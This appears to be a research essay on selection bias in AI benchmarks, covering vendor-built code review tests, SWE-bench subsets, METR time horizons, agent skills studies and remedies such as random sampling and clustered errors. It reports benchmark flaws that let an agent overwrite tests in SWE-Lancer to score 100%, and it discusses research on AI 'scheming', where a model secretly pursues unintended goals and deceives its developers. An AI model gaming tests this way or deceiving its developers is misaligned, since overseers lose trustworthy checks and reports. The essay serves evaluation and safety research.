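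Branford and Kraft overstate their case when they conclude that the deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", because they present no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems or influenced which ones Epoch AI kept. Unlike Greptile, OpenAI didn't write the test or grade its competitors with it. The secrecy is a better reason to criticize the deal, because mathematicians who wrote problems and readers who saw the o3 result couldn't take the funding into account if they didn't know about it.

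### Leaving one's own product out

A company can avoid the most obvious conflict by not testing its own products. Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, did this in its benchmark of 128 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, charts, software tools and databases. Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (*IB²*, 2026) tested eleven systems and state that none is an Iterate product or contains an Iterate component. They also disclose that Iterate paid the full $245.99 for running the models and that no vendor provided credits, discounts or early access.

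Stenstrom and colleagues don't claim that leaving out Iterate's result makes them neutral. All three work for Iterate, and several of the systems they ranked come from its competitors. Iterate also built the benchmark as an internal test for its own products before using it on anyone else's, so the tasks may reflect what was easy or hard for those products. They write of the missing result that "an absent row does not address it". If Iterate's products run on one of the tested models, the tasks could favour or penalise that model in the same way as a model-based filter.

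The tasks are private, so outsiders can't look for such a pattern. Stenstrom and colleagues admit that readers can't refute results from private tasks, and they suggest applying their procedure to someone else's public tasks next. They also list the threats to their results, with the likely direction and estimated size of each, but outsiders can't fully check these estimates without the tasks.

### The case for interested evaluators

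Companies with a product in the comparison often build the benchmark because nobody else has. Jai explains that code review has no natural answer key. Security researchers can use public databases of known vulnerabilities, but in code review, experts disagree about whether a missing check is a bug or a deliberate choice. Building a key takes specialists in several languages and a way to settle their disagreements. Even Martian, which had no product to promote, began with material from vendors.

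Benchmarking mostly takes people's time. Iterate spent under $250 to run eleven systems, whereas Scale AI's engineers needed 404 hours just to repair an existing coding benchmark. A company that sells review tools already employs people who can judge a reviewer's comments, and it needs tests for its own development.

Neutral evaluators may also know too little about the products to configure them correctly. Qodo's tool moved from fifth to second on Martian's test because, as shmulc reports, the first run had used an outdated and incorrect configuration. Qodo's engineers, who had the knowledge and motive to look for the mistake, noticed it. Vendors presumably make similar mistakes when they test competitors' tools, and they have less reason to notice them. Using default settings for every tool, as Greptile and Qodo did, reduces this problem, but the defaults may not suit each tool equally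 well.

The strongest argument for these benchmarks is that rivals can correct them if the data are public. Greptile linked to the comments each tool had made, and Augment could extend the answer key because the original collection was public. Augment then published its corrected data and scripts, which Propel and others reused. Each company had a commercial reason to find real faults in its predecessor's work, and each found some. This works only if a company publishes enough for others to recalculate the scores. In February 2026, Jai found that Qodo had published the tools' reviews but not the list of inserted problems it had used to score them.

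## How the choice of tasks reaches published findings

Researchers use benchmarks to make four common kinds of claim, and the choice of tasks can distort each one in a different way.

| Claim | Example | When it fails for the target population |
|---|---|---|
| Level | This agent fixes 70% of bugs | The chosen tasks are easier or harder than the rest |
| Ranking | Model A is better than model B | A has no lead on the rest, or too small a deficit to notice on the chosen tasks |
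| Trend | Ability doubles every few months | The gap between the chosen tasks and the rest changes over time |
| Effect | This tool helps agents | The tool helps more on the chosen tasks than on the rest |

A claim about the level of a score includes all of the benchmark's selection bias. The other three claims depend on differences between scores, so any bias the scores share cancels out.

### Levels move more than rankings

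GPT-4o's score doubled when OpenAI removed the SWE-bench tasks that its reviewers objected to, but the ranking of systems barely changed. Li compared 276 pairs of systems on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and on the 1,699 tasks that the reviewers had examined, and only two pairs changed order. Random draws of 500 tasks nearly always changed the order of between 0 and 6 pairs, so the human screening changed the ranking no more than a random draw would have.

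The result was similar for SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks selected from the full benchmark by a rule that favored limited scope. Four of 276 pairs changed order, compared with 1 to 9 for random selections. But both subsets come from the same Python projects as the full benchmark, so Li's comparison doesn't test whether a ranking stays the same in another programming language. In SWE-Bench++, changing the language reversed the order of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

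Li's most direct test of excluded material used WN18RR, a benchmark made from WordNet, a public database of word meanings joined by relations such as "is a kind of". A model receives one meaning and a relation, and ranks the other meanings by how likely they are to complete the link. WN18RR contains 41,105 meanings and leaves out another 71,094 that the same relations connect in WordNet. Li trained five models and a simple baseline on the larger network, then scored them twice on WN18RR's test questions, first with only the benchmark's meanings as possible answers and then with every meaning in the larger network.

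One of the 15 pairs of models reversed order between the answers the benchmark kept and the full set. The score was AUC, the share of wrong answers that a model ranks below the right one. DistMult led ConvE by 0.0057 on the kept answers but trailed it by 0.0104 on the full set. ConvE's score relative to DistMult's was 0.0253 higher on the excluded answers than on the kept ones, far more than the 0.0090 needed for a reversal.

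This reversal depended on how Li scored the models. Under mean reciprocal rank, which mostly rewards putting the right answer near the top, DistMult led on both sets. Half of the excluded meanings had only one link in the training data, compared with 8% of the kept ones. When Li gave more weight to the well-connected excluded meanings, so that the two sets matched, ConvE's lead disappeared. Li also did not correct for testing 15 pairs of models at once. On the benchmark's own answers, the two scoring methods ranked six of those pairs in opposite order, so the choice of measure mattered more here than the choice of answers.

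Results in other fields are less reassuring. Li cites earlier work on predicting which parts of a protein a cell chemically modifies, where the benchmark's makers had constructed the negative examples. One model outperformed another on those examples, but the ranking reversed in seven of eight tasks when researchers reconstructed the negatives. Li also cites a comparison of language models descended from Llama and Qwen, which were nearly tied on two sets of questions. Choosing questions by two features that predicted which family would do better produced gaps of 6 to 11 points in favor of either family.

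The choice of tasks changes scores more readily than rankings, but rankings are most stable when systems differ clearly in ability. When two models have different strengths and similar scores, the choice of tasks can easily change which one ranks higher, and these close results are often the ones leaderboard readers care about.

### Passing the tests and being usable

A benchmark score can also mislead because the benchmark contains only work that its builders know how to grade. In METR's August 2025 study of 18 issues from two open-source projects, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR's staff reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to merge, although four had passed the tests. They estimated that passing submissions would still need an average of 26 minutes of human work.

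The choice of issues could have biased this result in either direction. METR took only issues whose fixes came with tests, and it warns that such issues may be more clearly defined than most. An agent might do worse on ordinary ones. But both projects have unusually high standards for documentation and code quality, so their maintainers would reject code that many companies would accept.

METR's reviewers were not maintainers of the projects, and 15 submissions is a very small sample. A larger METR study, published in March 2026, dealt with both problems. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 solutions to 95 of its tasks, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Five models had produced the solutions between mid-2024 and late 2025.

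The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would get 50%. The adjusted rates were still an average of 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores. About half of the solutions that passed the tests would not have been merged.

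Since the tasks were the same, this gap comes from grading, not from selection bias. It still affects claims such as "this model can resolve 60% of issues", because they rely on the benchmark's standard instead of the maintainers'. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections.

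Work without convenient tests rarely gets into a coding benchmark. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two of the six lead the index Epoch calculates from benchmark results. Epoch's work is also a narrow sample, since few workplaces resemble a research group that studies AI.

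### Trends in how long a task AI can do

METR is best known for a chart that measures AI progress by the length of tasks that models can complete. Its staff and contractors wrote most of the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. The length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the AI takes. METR runs a model several times on each task and fits a curve of roughly this form:

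$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the probability of success on a task that takes a human expert time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's estimates for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These two figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.8.

Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. A different mix of these tasks would have given a different horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. If its success rate at that length had been 40%, and its odds of success had fallen in the same proportion at every other length,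 its horizon would have been about 1 hour 23 minutes, or 40% shorter.

Such a change might not alter the trend. If a harder mix lowered every model's odds of success in the same proportion, and $\beta$ were the same for all of them, every horizon would shrink by the same factor and the doubling time would stay the same. But the gap between METR's tasks and other work may grow over time. If it doubled every year, a horizon that doubled every four months on METR's tasks would double only every six months on the other work.

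There is some evidence that the trend is more robust than the horizons themselves. METR found similar exponential growth in several other domains, but with very different horizons. Horizons estimated from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, doubled about every five months but were almost four times as long as METR's in early 2026. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) kept METR's tasks but varied the assumed time people need for them. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but an error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

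A change in METR's task suite gives some evidence that the choice of tasks affects measured progress. In January 2026, METR expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The time-horizon estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The ratio of GPT-5's estimate to GPT-4's therefore grew by a factor of 2.4 or 3.6, depending on the GPT-4 version, although the models were the same. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs.

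Time horizon may also be an uneven measure of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A period of fast growth in measured horizons could partly reflect models passing through this easier range.

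METR's maintainer study is weaker evidence. The share of solutions that maintainers would merge rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but METR calls this only suggestive. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that were the best available when released.

### METR's replies and the late-2026 estimates

METR answers many objections by limiting what the horizon means. It warns that the tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that they are "cleaner" than real work because they are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Its human experts also start with no knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is what a new hire might do in two hours. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. An eight-hour horizon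 therefore doesn't mean that AI can do a professional's daily job.

By 2026, models had also become too capable for the suite to measure reliably. In March, METR reported that correcting one error in its analysis had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. In May, it added a warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which uses a new suite of longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold every year.

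Models did much worse on tasks that required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These additions make METR's tasks more varied, but METR still chose them, and its own staff decided whether the evaluation designs were useful.

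*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal estimate for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam attributes part of the difference to selection bias, because benchmarks favour work that a computer can mark right or wrong.

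The comparison supports METR's warning that horizons differ enormously between kinds of work. Its implications for METR's own measurements are less clear, because Naam had to convert Epoch's index into METR's unit to get the longer horizons, and the companies' tasks differed from METR's in much more than how easy they were to grade. Naam also found that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. This is a stronger challenge to the trend, but it covers only one company and a few months.

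### Whether written skills help agents

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and examples, that an AI agent can read while it works. To measure whether skills help, researchers run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the skills. This controls for each task's general difficulty, but the average effect still depends on which tasks the researchers chose.

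*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a large average benefit, but *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found almost none.

| | SkillsBench | SWE-Skills-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Tasks submitted by contributors | 98 public skills |
| Author of the tasks | People | A language model, using the text of the skill |
| Number of tasks | 87 in eight fields | 980 in software engineering |
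| Score | Share of tasks passed | Average share of checks passed |
| Without skills | 33.9% | 76.6% |
| With skills | 50.5% | 76.9% |

The difference in subject explains only a little of this. On SkillsBench's 16 software engineering tasks, skills still added 11.6 points. The choice of models doesn't explain it either, because the two models that appear in both studies also gained far more in SkillsBench. Kimi K2.6 gained 20.6 points in SkillsBench, but in SWE-Skills-Bench it lost 0.3 points with one agent program and gained 0.6 with another. GPT-5.4 mini gained 11.5 points in SkillsBench and 0.8 in SWE-Skills-Bench. However, the two studies ran these models with different agent programs.

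The SkillsBench maintainers rejected tasks that showed no measurable difference with and without skills, which would directly raise the average gain from skills. Suppose skills made no difference on 43 of 130 otherwise acceptable tasks. An average gain of 16.6 points on the remaining 87 would be only 11.1 points across all 130. Li and colleagues call the rejected tasks "low-signal", which makes sense for comparing skills, but someone deciding whether to install a skill also has tasks on which it would do nothing.

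The ten tasks that benefited most from skills account for nearly half of the total gain. Skills added an average of 67 points on those tasks and about 10 points on the other 77. The researchers found recurring features in the skills for the top ten, such as details of the file format that the tests expected. An automatic check rejected skills that gave away a particular solution, but a contributor who supplies both a task and a skill can still fit the skill to the task more closely than a user would.

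In SWE-Skills-Bench, a model wrote ten tasks from each skill, which should favour the skill because every task is meant to exercise it. But each task also came with detailed requirements and acceptance criteria, which may already have given the agent much of the information the skill would have supplied. In a third of the 3,920 comparisons, the agent passed every check both with and without the skill, so the skill could not have raised its score.

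Han and colleagues classify 92 of the 98 skills as having no significant effect, four as helpful and two as harmful. At their threshold, chance alone could produce up to about five significant results among 98 skills that did nothing. The largest benefit is probably real, because it appeared in all four set-ups and on nine of the ten tasks. The skill behind it recommended a particular software library, and the tasks called for that library. A model had written those tasks from the skill's text, so the result partly measures whether the agent was given that recommendation.

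Comparing the two studies is still useful, although it can't isolate the effect of task selection. SkillsBench is evidence that a well-matched skill can help a lot on a task that needs it, while SWE-Skills-Bench is evidence that adding a public skill to an already detailed coding task usually changes little. Neither study's average is a good estimate of how much skills help in everyday use.

Even on a fixed set of tasks, the effect of skills depends on the agent. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran SkillsBench's 87 tasks with nine combinations of model and agent program. On 32 of the tasks, the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. Some of these differences could be due to chance, but a single figure for how much skills help would hide any that are real.

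### Safety claims and existence proofs

Safety researchers often choose scenarios because they expect a model to behave badly in them. Whether this deliberate selection weakens a finding depends on the claim. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) criticise research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They compare it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers relied heavily on anecdotes and read too many human traits into the animals' behaviour. They argue that much of the evidence for scheming similarly depends on a few striking results from scenarios the investigators built themselves.

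A defender of this research can reply that one genuine case is enough to show that a model can deceive its developers, however unusual the scenario, so a representative sample isn't needed. Searching for the most revealing scenarios is then a sensible method, because random samples of ordinary use would be a slow way to find rare behaviour.

The reply works only for claims about what is possible. If a model schemes in 50 of 100 scenarios that investigators designed to provoke it, the 50% rate applies to those scenarios and can't be used to estimate how often the model schemes in ordinary use. The same limit applies to reassuring results. If a model behaves well in 300 situations drawn at random from its normal work, its true rate of bad behaviour there is probably below 1%. That estimate isn't justified if investigators picked the situations.

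An existence proof also needs the one case to be genuine. The model might have followed a hint in its instructions or treated the situation as a story. Summerfield and colleagues' objection is strongest for this problem, because investigators who both write a scenario and interpret the response can make the same mistake in both. A control condition without the hint might fix this, but a wider sample wouldn't.

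### From a measurement to a forecast

When people repeat a finding, they often leave out its limits. METR's time horizon is a good example because METR clearly states that its headline measure allows the model to fail half the time, uses mostly software tasks, and compares the model with people who are new to the project.

Faisal's headline in November 2026 was "AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work". It included the important caveat that AI still failed "the Judgment Test", but left out the success rate and the restriction to technical work. A reader could reasonably take it to mean that AI can do an ordinary employee's job for a week.

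Both Faisal and Newsroom America write that METR's original chart showed task length doubling every four months, but *METR Time Horizons* gives METR's earlier estimate as seven months. Someone who compares the new figure of 3.6 months with four will think the pace has hardly changed, when the estimated doubling time has roughly halved. Part of that drop followed a change in the tasks.

Forecasts that use the measure may omit even the type of work. Naam summarises influential forecasts as predicting that, by next year, AI should complete tasks "that would take humans years". That sentence gives no success rate or field of work. *METR Time Horizons* goes further, using the growth rate on METR's benchmark to suggest a median of three years until artificial general intelligence, which would have to handle far more than software tasks. However, it also predicts that growth will slow.

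News coverage can also drop the caveats from discouraging findings. The Decoder reported that about half of the AI solutions that passed SWE-bench's tests "would never get merged" by maintainers. METR had found that maintainers wouldn't merge them as submitted, and had said that revision or better instructions might fix many of the problems.

Forecasters can use an estimate while acknowledging its limits. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, revised her expectations using METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. She explained that this meant success on about half of software tasks of that length, gave the 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and wrote that she didn't take the number literally. In January, she had predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. The November estimate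 of about a work week is close to 40 hours, although METR measured it on a different set of tasks.

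## Limiting the bias and testing for it

A team can prevent some selection bias while building a benchmark and look for the rest afterwards. It can't remove all the bias, because someone has to decide which work the benchmark should represent. The table lists six steps in the order a team would take them.

| Step | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the target population and sampling frame | Claims that go further than anyone intended | Work that the frame doesn't reach |
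| 2. Fix the inclusion rules before running any model | Dropping tasks because of their results | Rules that happen to favour easy or hard tasks |
| 3. Draw at random from the tasks that qualify | Personal preference among those tasks | Everything the rules exclude |
| 4. Have different people choose, write and grade | One person's misreading affecting all three | Assumptions that the people share |
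| 5. Log every rejected task | Exclusions that nobody can examine | Tasks that nobody thought of |
| 6. Publish stakes and filter models | Mistaking an interested evaluator for a neutral one | The bias itself |

### Before anyone runs a model

A statement of the target population should be specific enough for someone to count what falls outside it. "Software engineering" is too vague, but "bug fixes to the Python services that our company runs" would work, and the sampling frame could then be every pull request merged into those services during 2026. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends that researchers describe and justify how they sampled a benchmark's problems and, if they didn't sample at random, discuss how this affects the generality of their conclusions. Li adds that a ranking claim should name its metric, since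 changing the metric can reverse the order of two models.

Fixing the inclusion rules early is difficult because some faults appear only when a model attempts the task. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, advise teams to look for odd results in pilot runs. For example, if agents keep failing a task that looks easy, it may be impossible. To follow this advice without letting results influence the selection, a team can run the pilot with a model that it won't rank, then ask someone who hasn't seen the results to judge whether a suspicious task is faulty. That person should also get some tasks that the model solved. If the team examines only failures, it will remove tasks that are unfairly hard and keep those with lenient graders, which raises the score.

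If 3,000 tasks qualify for the random draw and the team can check only 300, it numbers the tasks, puts them in random order with a random number generator, and takes the first 300. It publishes the generator's starting value so that anyone can repeat the draw. If nearly all the tasks are in Python, the team can draw separately within each language and then weight the results by each language's share of the qualifying tasks. If a drawn task is faulty, the team replaces it with the next one in the random order, so nobody chooses the replacement.

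A team that writes its own tasks has no existing list to sample from, but it can make one. It could ask engineers to list every change they made in the past month, draw some of those changes at random and have authors write similar tasks. The authors would still decide the details of each task, but not its subject.

### Dividing the work and recording it

Separating the roles takes time, and a small team may not have enough people. The useful version that takes the least work is probably to have one person write the task and another write the grader from the description alone. If the description is ambiguous, the reference solution will often fail the tests, and the team will notice. However, two colleagues who work from the same brief will still miss whatever it leaves out.

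The log should record where each candidate came from, who rejected it, why, and whether that person had seen any model's results. Without the total number of candidates, which Vrdoljak and colleagues left out, a reader can't calculate a rejection rate.

Written rules are not enough, because teams don't always follow them exactly. In Li's audit of ten benchmarks, five had restrictions that their documentation didn't fully describe. One of them, ogbl-citation2, tests whether a model can predict which papers a given paper cites. It evaluates a paper from 2019 only if at least six of its references are also in the dataset. FB15k-237, a benchmark of facts connecting people, places and things, lacks 71 entries that its construction rule would apparently have kept. These decisions may be harmless, but a log of them would have let users judge whether they were.

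The last step is disclosure, which doesn't correct scores but helps readers see which comparisons to distrust. Li recommends that teams disclose not only their funding and products but also every model used as a filter, the line it belongs to, and the exact filtering rule, including how it treats ties. Teams should report those models' results separately and state whether the scored answers are the same ones the filter used. If they are, readers know that the filter can only have lowered those models' scores.

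### Comparing the kept tasks with the excluded ones

The most direct test for selection bias is to run a model on the tasks that the team left out. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) provide a good example in *RealSWE*. To see how coding agents cope with the short, casual requests that developers actually send, they rewrote tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro in that style.

The experiment selected tasks using conditions that don't depend on whether a model can solve them. It removed different kinds of information from each task, so every task originally had to contain all of them. A bug report needed five kinds, including the desired behaviour and the steps to reproduce the bug, while a feature request needed three. Of 1,229 tasks, 403 qualified, some only after the researchers added missing details about the software environment. An AI judge then found problems in 22 of the rewritten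 tasks, which left 381.

| | Kept | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 381 | 848 |
| Solved by DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 63.0% |
| Average lines edited in the reference solution | 134 | 94 |
| Median lines edited | 62 | 38 |
| Repositories | 21 | 23 |
| Effective number of repositories (adjusted for unequal shares) | 13.9 | 11.0 |

Kim and colleagues correctly conclude that the kept tasks are not easier, smaller or more concentrated in a few projects. They also conclude that the selection is unbiased, which doesn't follow, because selecting harder tasks biases a benchmark as much as selecting easier ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 9.1 percentage points fewer of the kept tasks than of the dropped ones. Its success rate on all 1,229 tasks was about 60.2%, and the kept tasks understate it by 6.3 points.

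The difference in required information explains some of this. The rule kept 49% of the feature requests but only 23% of the bug fixes, which are easier. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 48.3% of the kept feature requests and 59.4% of the kept bug fixes. At those rates, it would have solved 55.9% of tasks in the original mix, so the change in mix accounts for about 2 of the 6.3 points.

The changed mix probably also made the effect of realistic wording look about a point too small. Across seven models, that wording lowered the success rate by an average of 6.4 points, with drops of 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for feature requests. With the original mix, the average drop would have been about 7.4 points, assuming that the excluded tasks of each type would have shown the same average drop as the kept ones.

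The comparison uses only one model, so it can't show whether the selection favoured some models over others. On the original wording of the kept tasks, Qwen3.7 Plus led MiMo V2.5 Pro by 1.0 point. The selection excluded 69% of the pool, so that lead would disappear on the whole pool if it were about 1.4 points smaller on the excluded tasks than on the kept ones.

The other limit is that all 1,229 tasks came from finished benchmarks and could be run. A team can't run a model on a project that it failed to install, but it can still compare the tasks from that project with the tasks it kept, using whatever it knows about them, such as the size of the fix or the severity of the bug. Bird and colleagues made this kind of comparison for bugs that had no recorded link to a fix.

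### Removing a source, changing the analysis and building a second set

A team can also recalculate its results leaving out one repository or one author at a time. If a source supplies a share $p$ of the tasks, and a model scores $d$ points higher on them than on the rest, leaving the source out lowers the model's score by $pd$. The same formula applies to one model's lead over another. Suppose one author wrote 12 of the 100 tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE, and Claude Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra was 30 points larger on those tasks than on the others. Leaving that author out would reduce the lead by 0.12 × 30 = 3.6 points, from 3.6 points to zero.

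Outsiders can do this calculation if the team publishes an anonymous label for each task's author along with the results. It will show whether a result depends on one person or project, but it can't detect a preference that all the authors share, because that preference will still affect the tasks left in every reduced set.

Rerunning the analysis under other defensible choices lets readers see whether the result depended on one of those choices, as Nießl and colleagues' 288 rankings did. A benchmark team might vary the treatment of unfinished runs, the credit for partial solutions and the weight of each kind of task. It should list the options before it sees any results and then report the full range. Otherwise it has only given itself more results to choose from. The range comes only from the tasks that the team kept, so it can't show what the missing tasks would have added.

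Building a second set of tasks is a more thorough test, but it costs much more. An outside team builds its own benchmark from the written specification, without seeing the original tasks. Both teams then run the same models in the same set-up. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, something the specification doesn't mention is affecting the choice of tasks or the grading.

Small benchmarks limit what such a test can detect. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 on ExpertCrowd-SWE's 100 tasks is 4.7 points. If a second set had the same margin, the difference between the two scores would have a margin of almost 7 points, so a bias of 4 or 5 points would often go unnoticed. The two sets will also share any flaws in the specification. If it excludes simple tasks, both sets will lack them. Nobody can do the test properly when a company keeps its authoring manual private, as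 Scale AI does for SWE Atlas.

### When a few people write most of the tasks

Tasks by the same author tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of tasks by different people. Statisticians describe the resemblance with a correlation $\rho$ between the results on two tasks by the same author. If $n$ tasks come from authors who each wrote $m$ of them, the tasks carry about as much information as

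$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent tasks. ExpertCrowd-SWE has 100 tasks from 17 authors, or 5.9 each on average. Nobody has published the correlation, but with an assumed value of 0.1 the denominator is 1 + 4.9 × 0.1 = 1.49, and the 100 tasks are worth about 67. With a correlation of 0.2 they would be worth 51. If every author's tasks all gave identical results, they would be worth 17, one for each author.

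The effective number of independent tasks is also lower when some authors write much more than others. If one person had written 20 tasks and 16 others had written five each, a correlation of 0.1 between tasks by the same author would make the 100 tasks equivalent to about 59 independent ones.

Each additional task from the same people adds less information. With a correlation of 0.1 between tasks by the same author, 1,000 tasks from 17 authors would be worth about 147 independent ones, and no number of tasks from those 17 could be worth more than 170. A team in this position would gain more from recruiting new authors.

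Vrdoljak and colleagues treated the tasks as independent when they calculated their intervals. With a correlation of 0.1, Claude Opus 5.5's margin of 4.7 points would grow to about 5.7. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, studied texts by the same person and found that accurate intervals need a second correction, for the small number of people. With 17 authors, that correction would widen the margin to about 6.2 points.

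A team that knows who wrote each task can use the correlation found in the results instead of assuming one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to do this by calculating "clustered" standard errors. The method suits any group of related questions, such as several about one passage of text. Kim and colleagues similarly resampled whole repositories instead of single tasks. When two models are compared, the correction depends on how similar the difference between them is across an author's tasks, so it may be larger or smaller than for a single score.

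Many benchmark makers don't report uncertainty. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), only 16% of the 445 articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

None of these intervals accounts for selection bias. If the brief led all 17 authors away from routine work, 1,700 authors with the same brief would produce a narrower interval around the same wrong value. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, likewise treats enough trials and representative inputs as separate requirements for tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour.

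### ScopeCard and the Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Li wrote a program called ScopeCard that checks benchmarks whose tasks were selected by a fixed rule. The user supplies the benchmark's files, a list of the whole population of tasks and a description of how the benchmark scores models. ScopeCard matches the benchmark to the list and reports the share of the population that was excluded. For metrics that allow it, it also calculates the break-even difference at which a model's lead disappears.

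ScopeCard can also detect a selection that doesn't match its description. It measures the overlap between the released set and the set that the stated rule would produce, as the number of items in both divided by the number in either, so identical sets score 1. For WN18, the benchmark from which WN18RR was made, the overlap was 0.149, and the best simple rule ScopeCard could find reached 0.595. In trials on artificial benchmarks, ScopeCard nearly always recognised the true rule when Li had moved up to 2% of the items at random, but never when Li had moved 5% or more. A modest amount of hand-picking after applying a rule would therefore show up as a mismatch.

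ScopeCard needs a list of the population, but for three of the ten benchmarks in Li's audit the list wasn't available or didn't match the files. Benchmarks with authored tasks have no such list. Even with a list, ScopeCard can't show whether the actual difference exceeds the break-even.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, by Zhu and colleagues, mostly detects faults other than selection bias. Its three parts cover the tasks (including whether they are solvable and whether an agent could find the answers), the graders, and how the benchmark's makers report results. When Zhu and colleagues applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks, they found faulty tasks in seven, faulty grading in seven, and shortcomings in the reporting of all ten.

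Some of the faults were large. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, 38% of the airline tasks ask for something impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed. For these tasks, the grader checks only that the booking data stayed the same, so an agent that does nothing passes them all. Such an agent outscored one based on GPT-4o. In SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the tests and score 100% without doing any work. OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, underestimated one agent by 28 points on its browser tasks because websites had changed since its release, breaking 13 of the 46 tasks.

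These faults distort scores as much as selection bias can, and a team should fix them first, because comparing kept and excluded tasks means little if the graders are wrong. But most of the checklist concerns tasks already in the benchmark. It asks teams to specify the ability they want to measure and justify how their tasks measure it, which might lead a careful team to think about coverage. A benchmark with 500 well-made tasks from a single project could still meet most of the checklist's criteria.

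### Letting developers supply the tasks

Researchers can also leave the choice of tasks to the people who need the work done. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did this in a randomised trial at METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The trial measured how much AI tools help people, not how well a model scores, but a benchmark team could collect tasks in the same way.

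Sixteen developers listed issues they wanted to resolve in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI on each issue. The researchers chose none of the issues, and the developers couldn't assign easier ones to be done with or without AI because they had chosen them before the toss.

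The developers completed 246 issues and took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

Becker and colleagues reran the analysis using different methods and assumptions. A simple comparison of average times gave a slowdown of 34%. This was higher than the main estimate because the issues done with AI happened to be somewhat harder, which the main analysis corrects for using the developers' forecasts. Extreme assumptions about missing data gave slowdowns of 14% and 23%. They found a slowdown each time, but its size was less certain.

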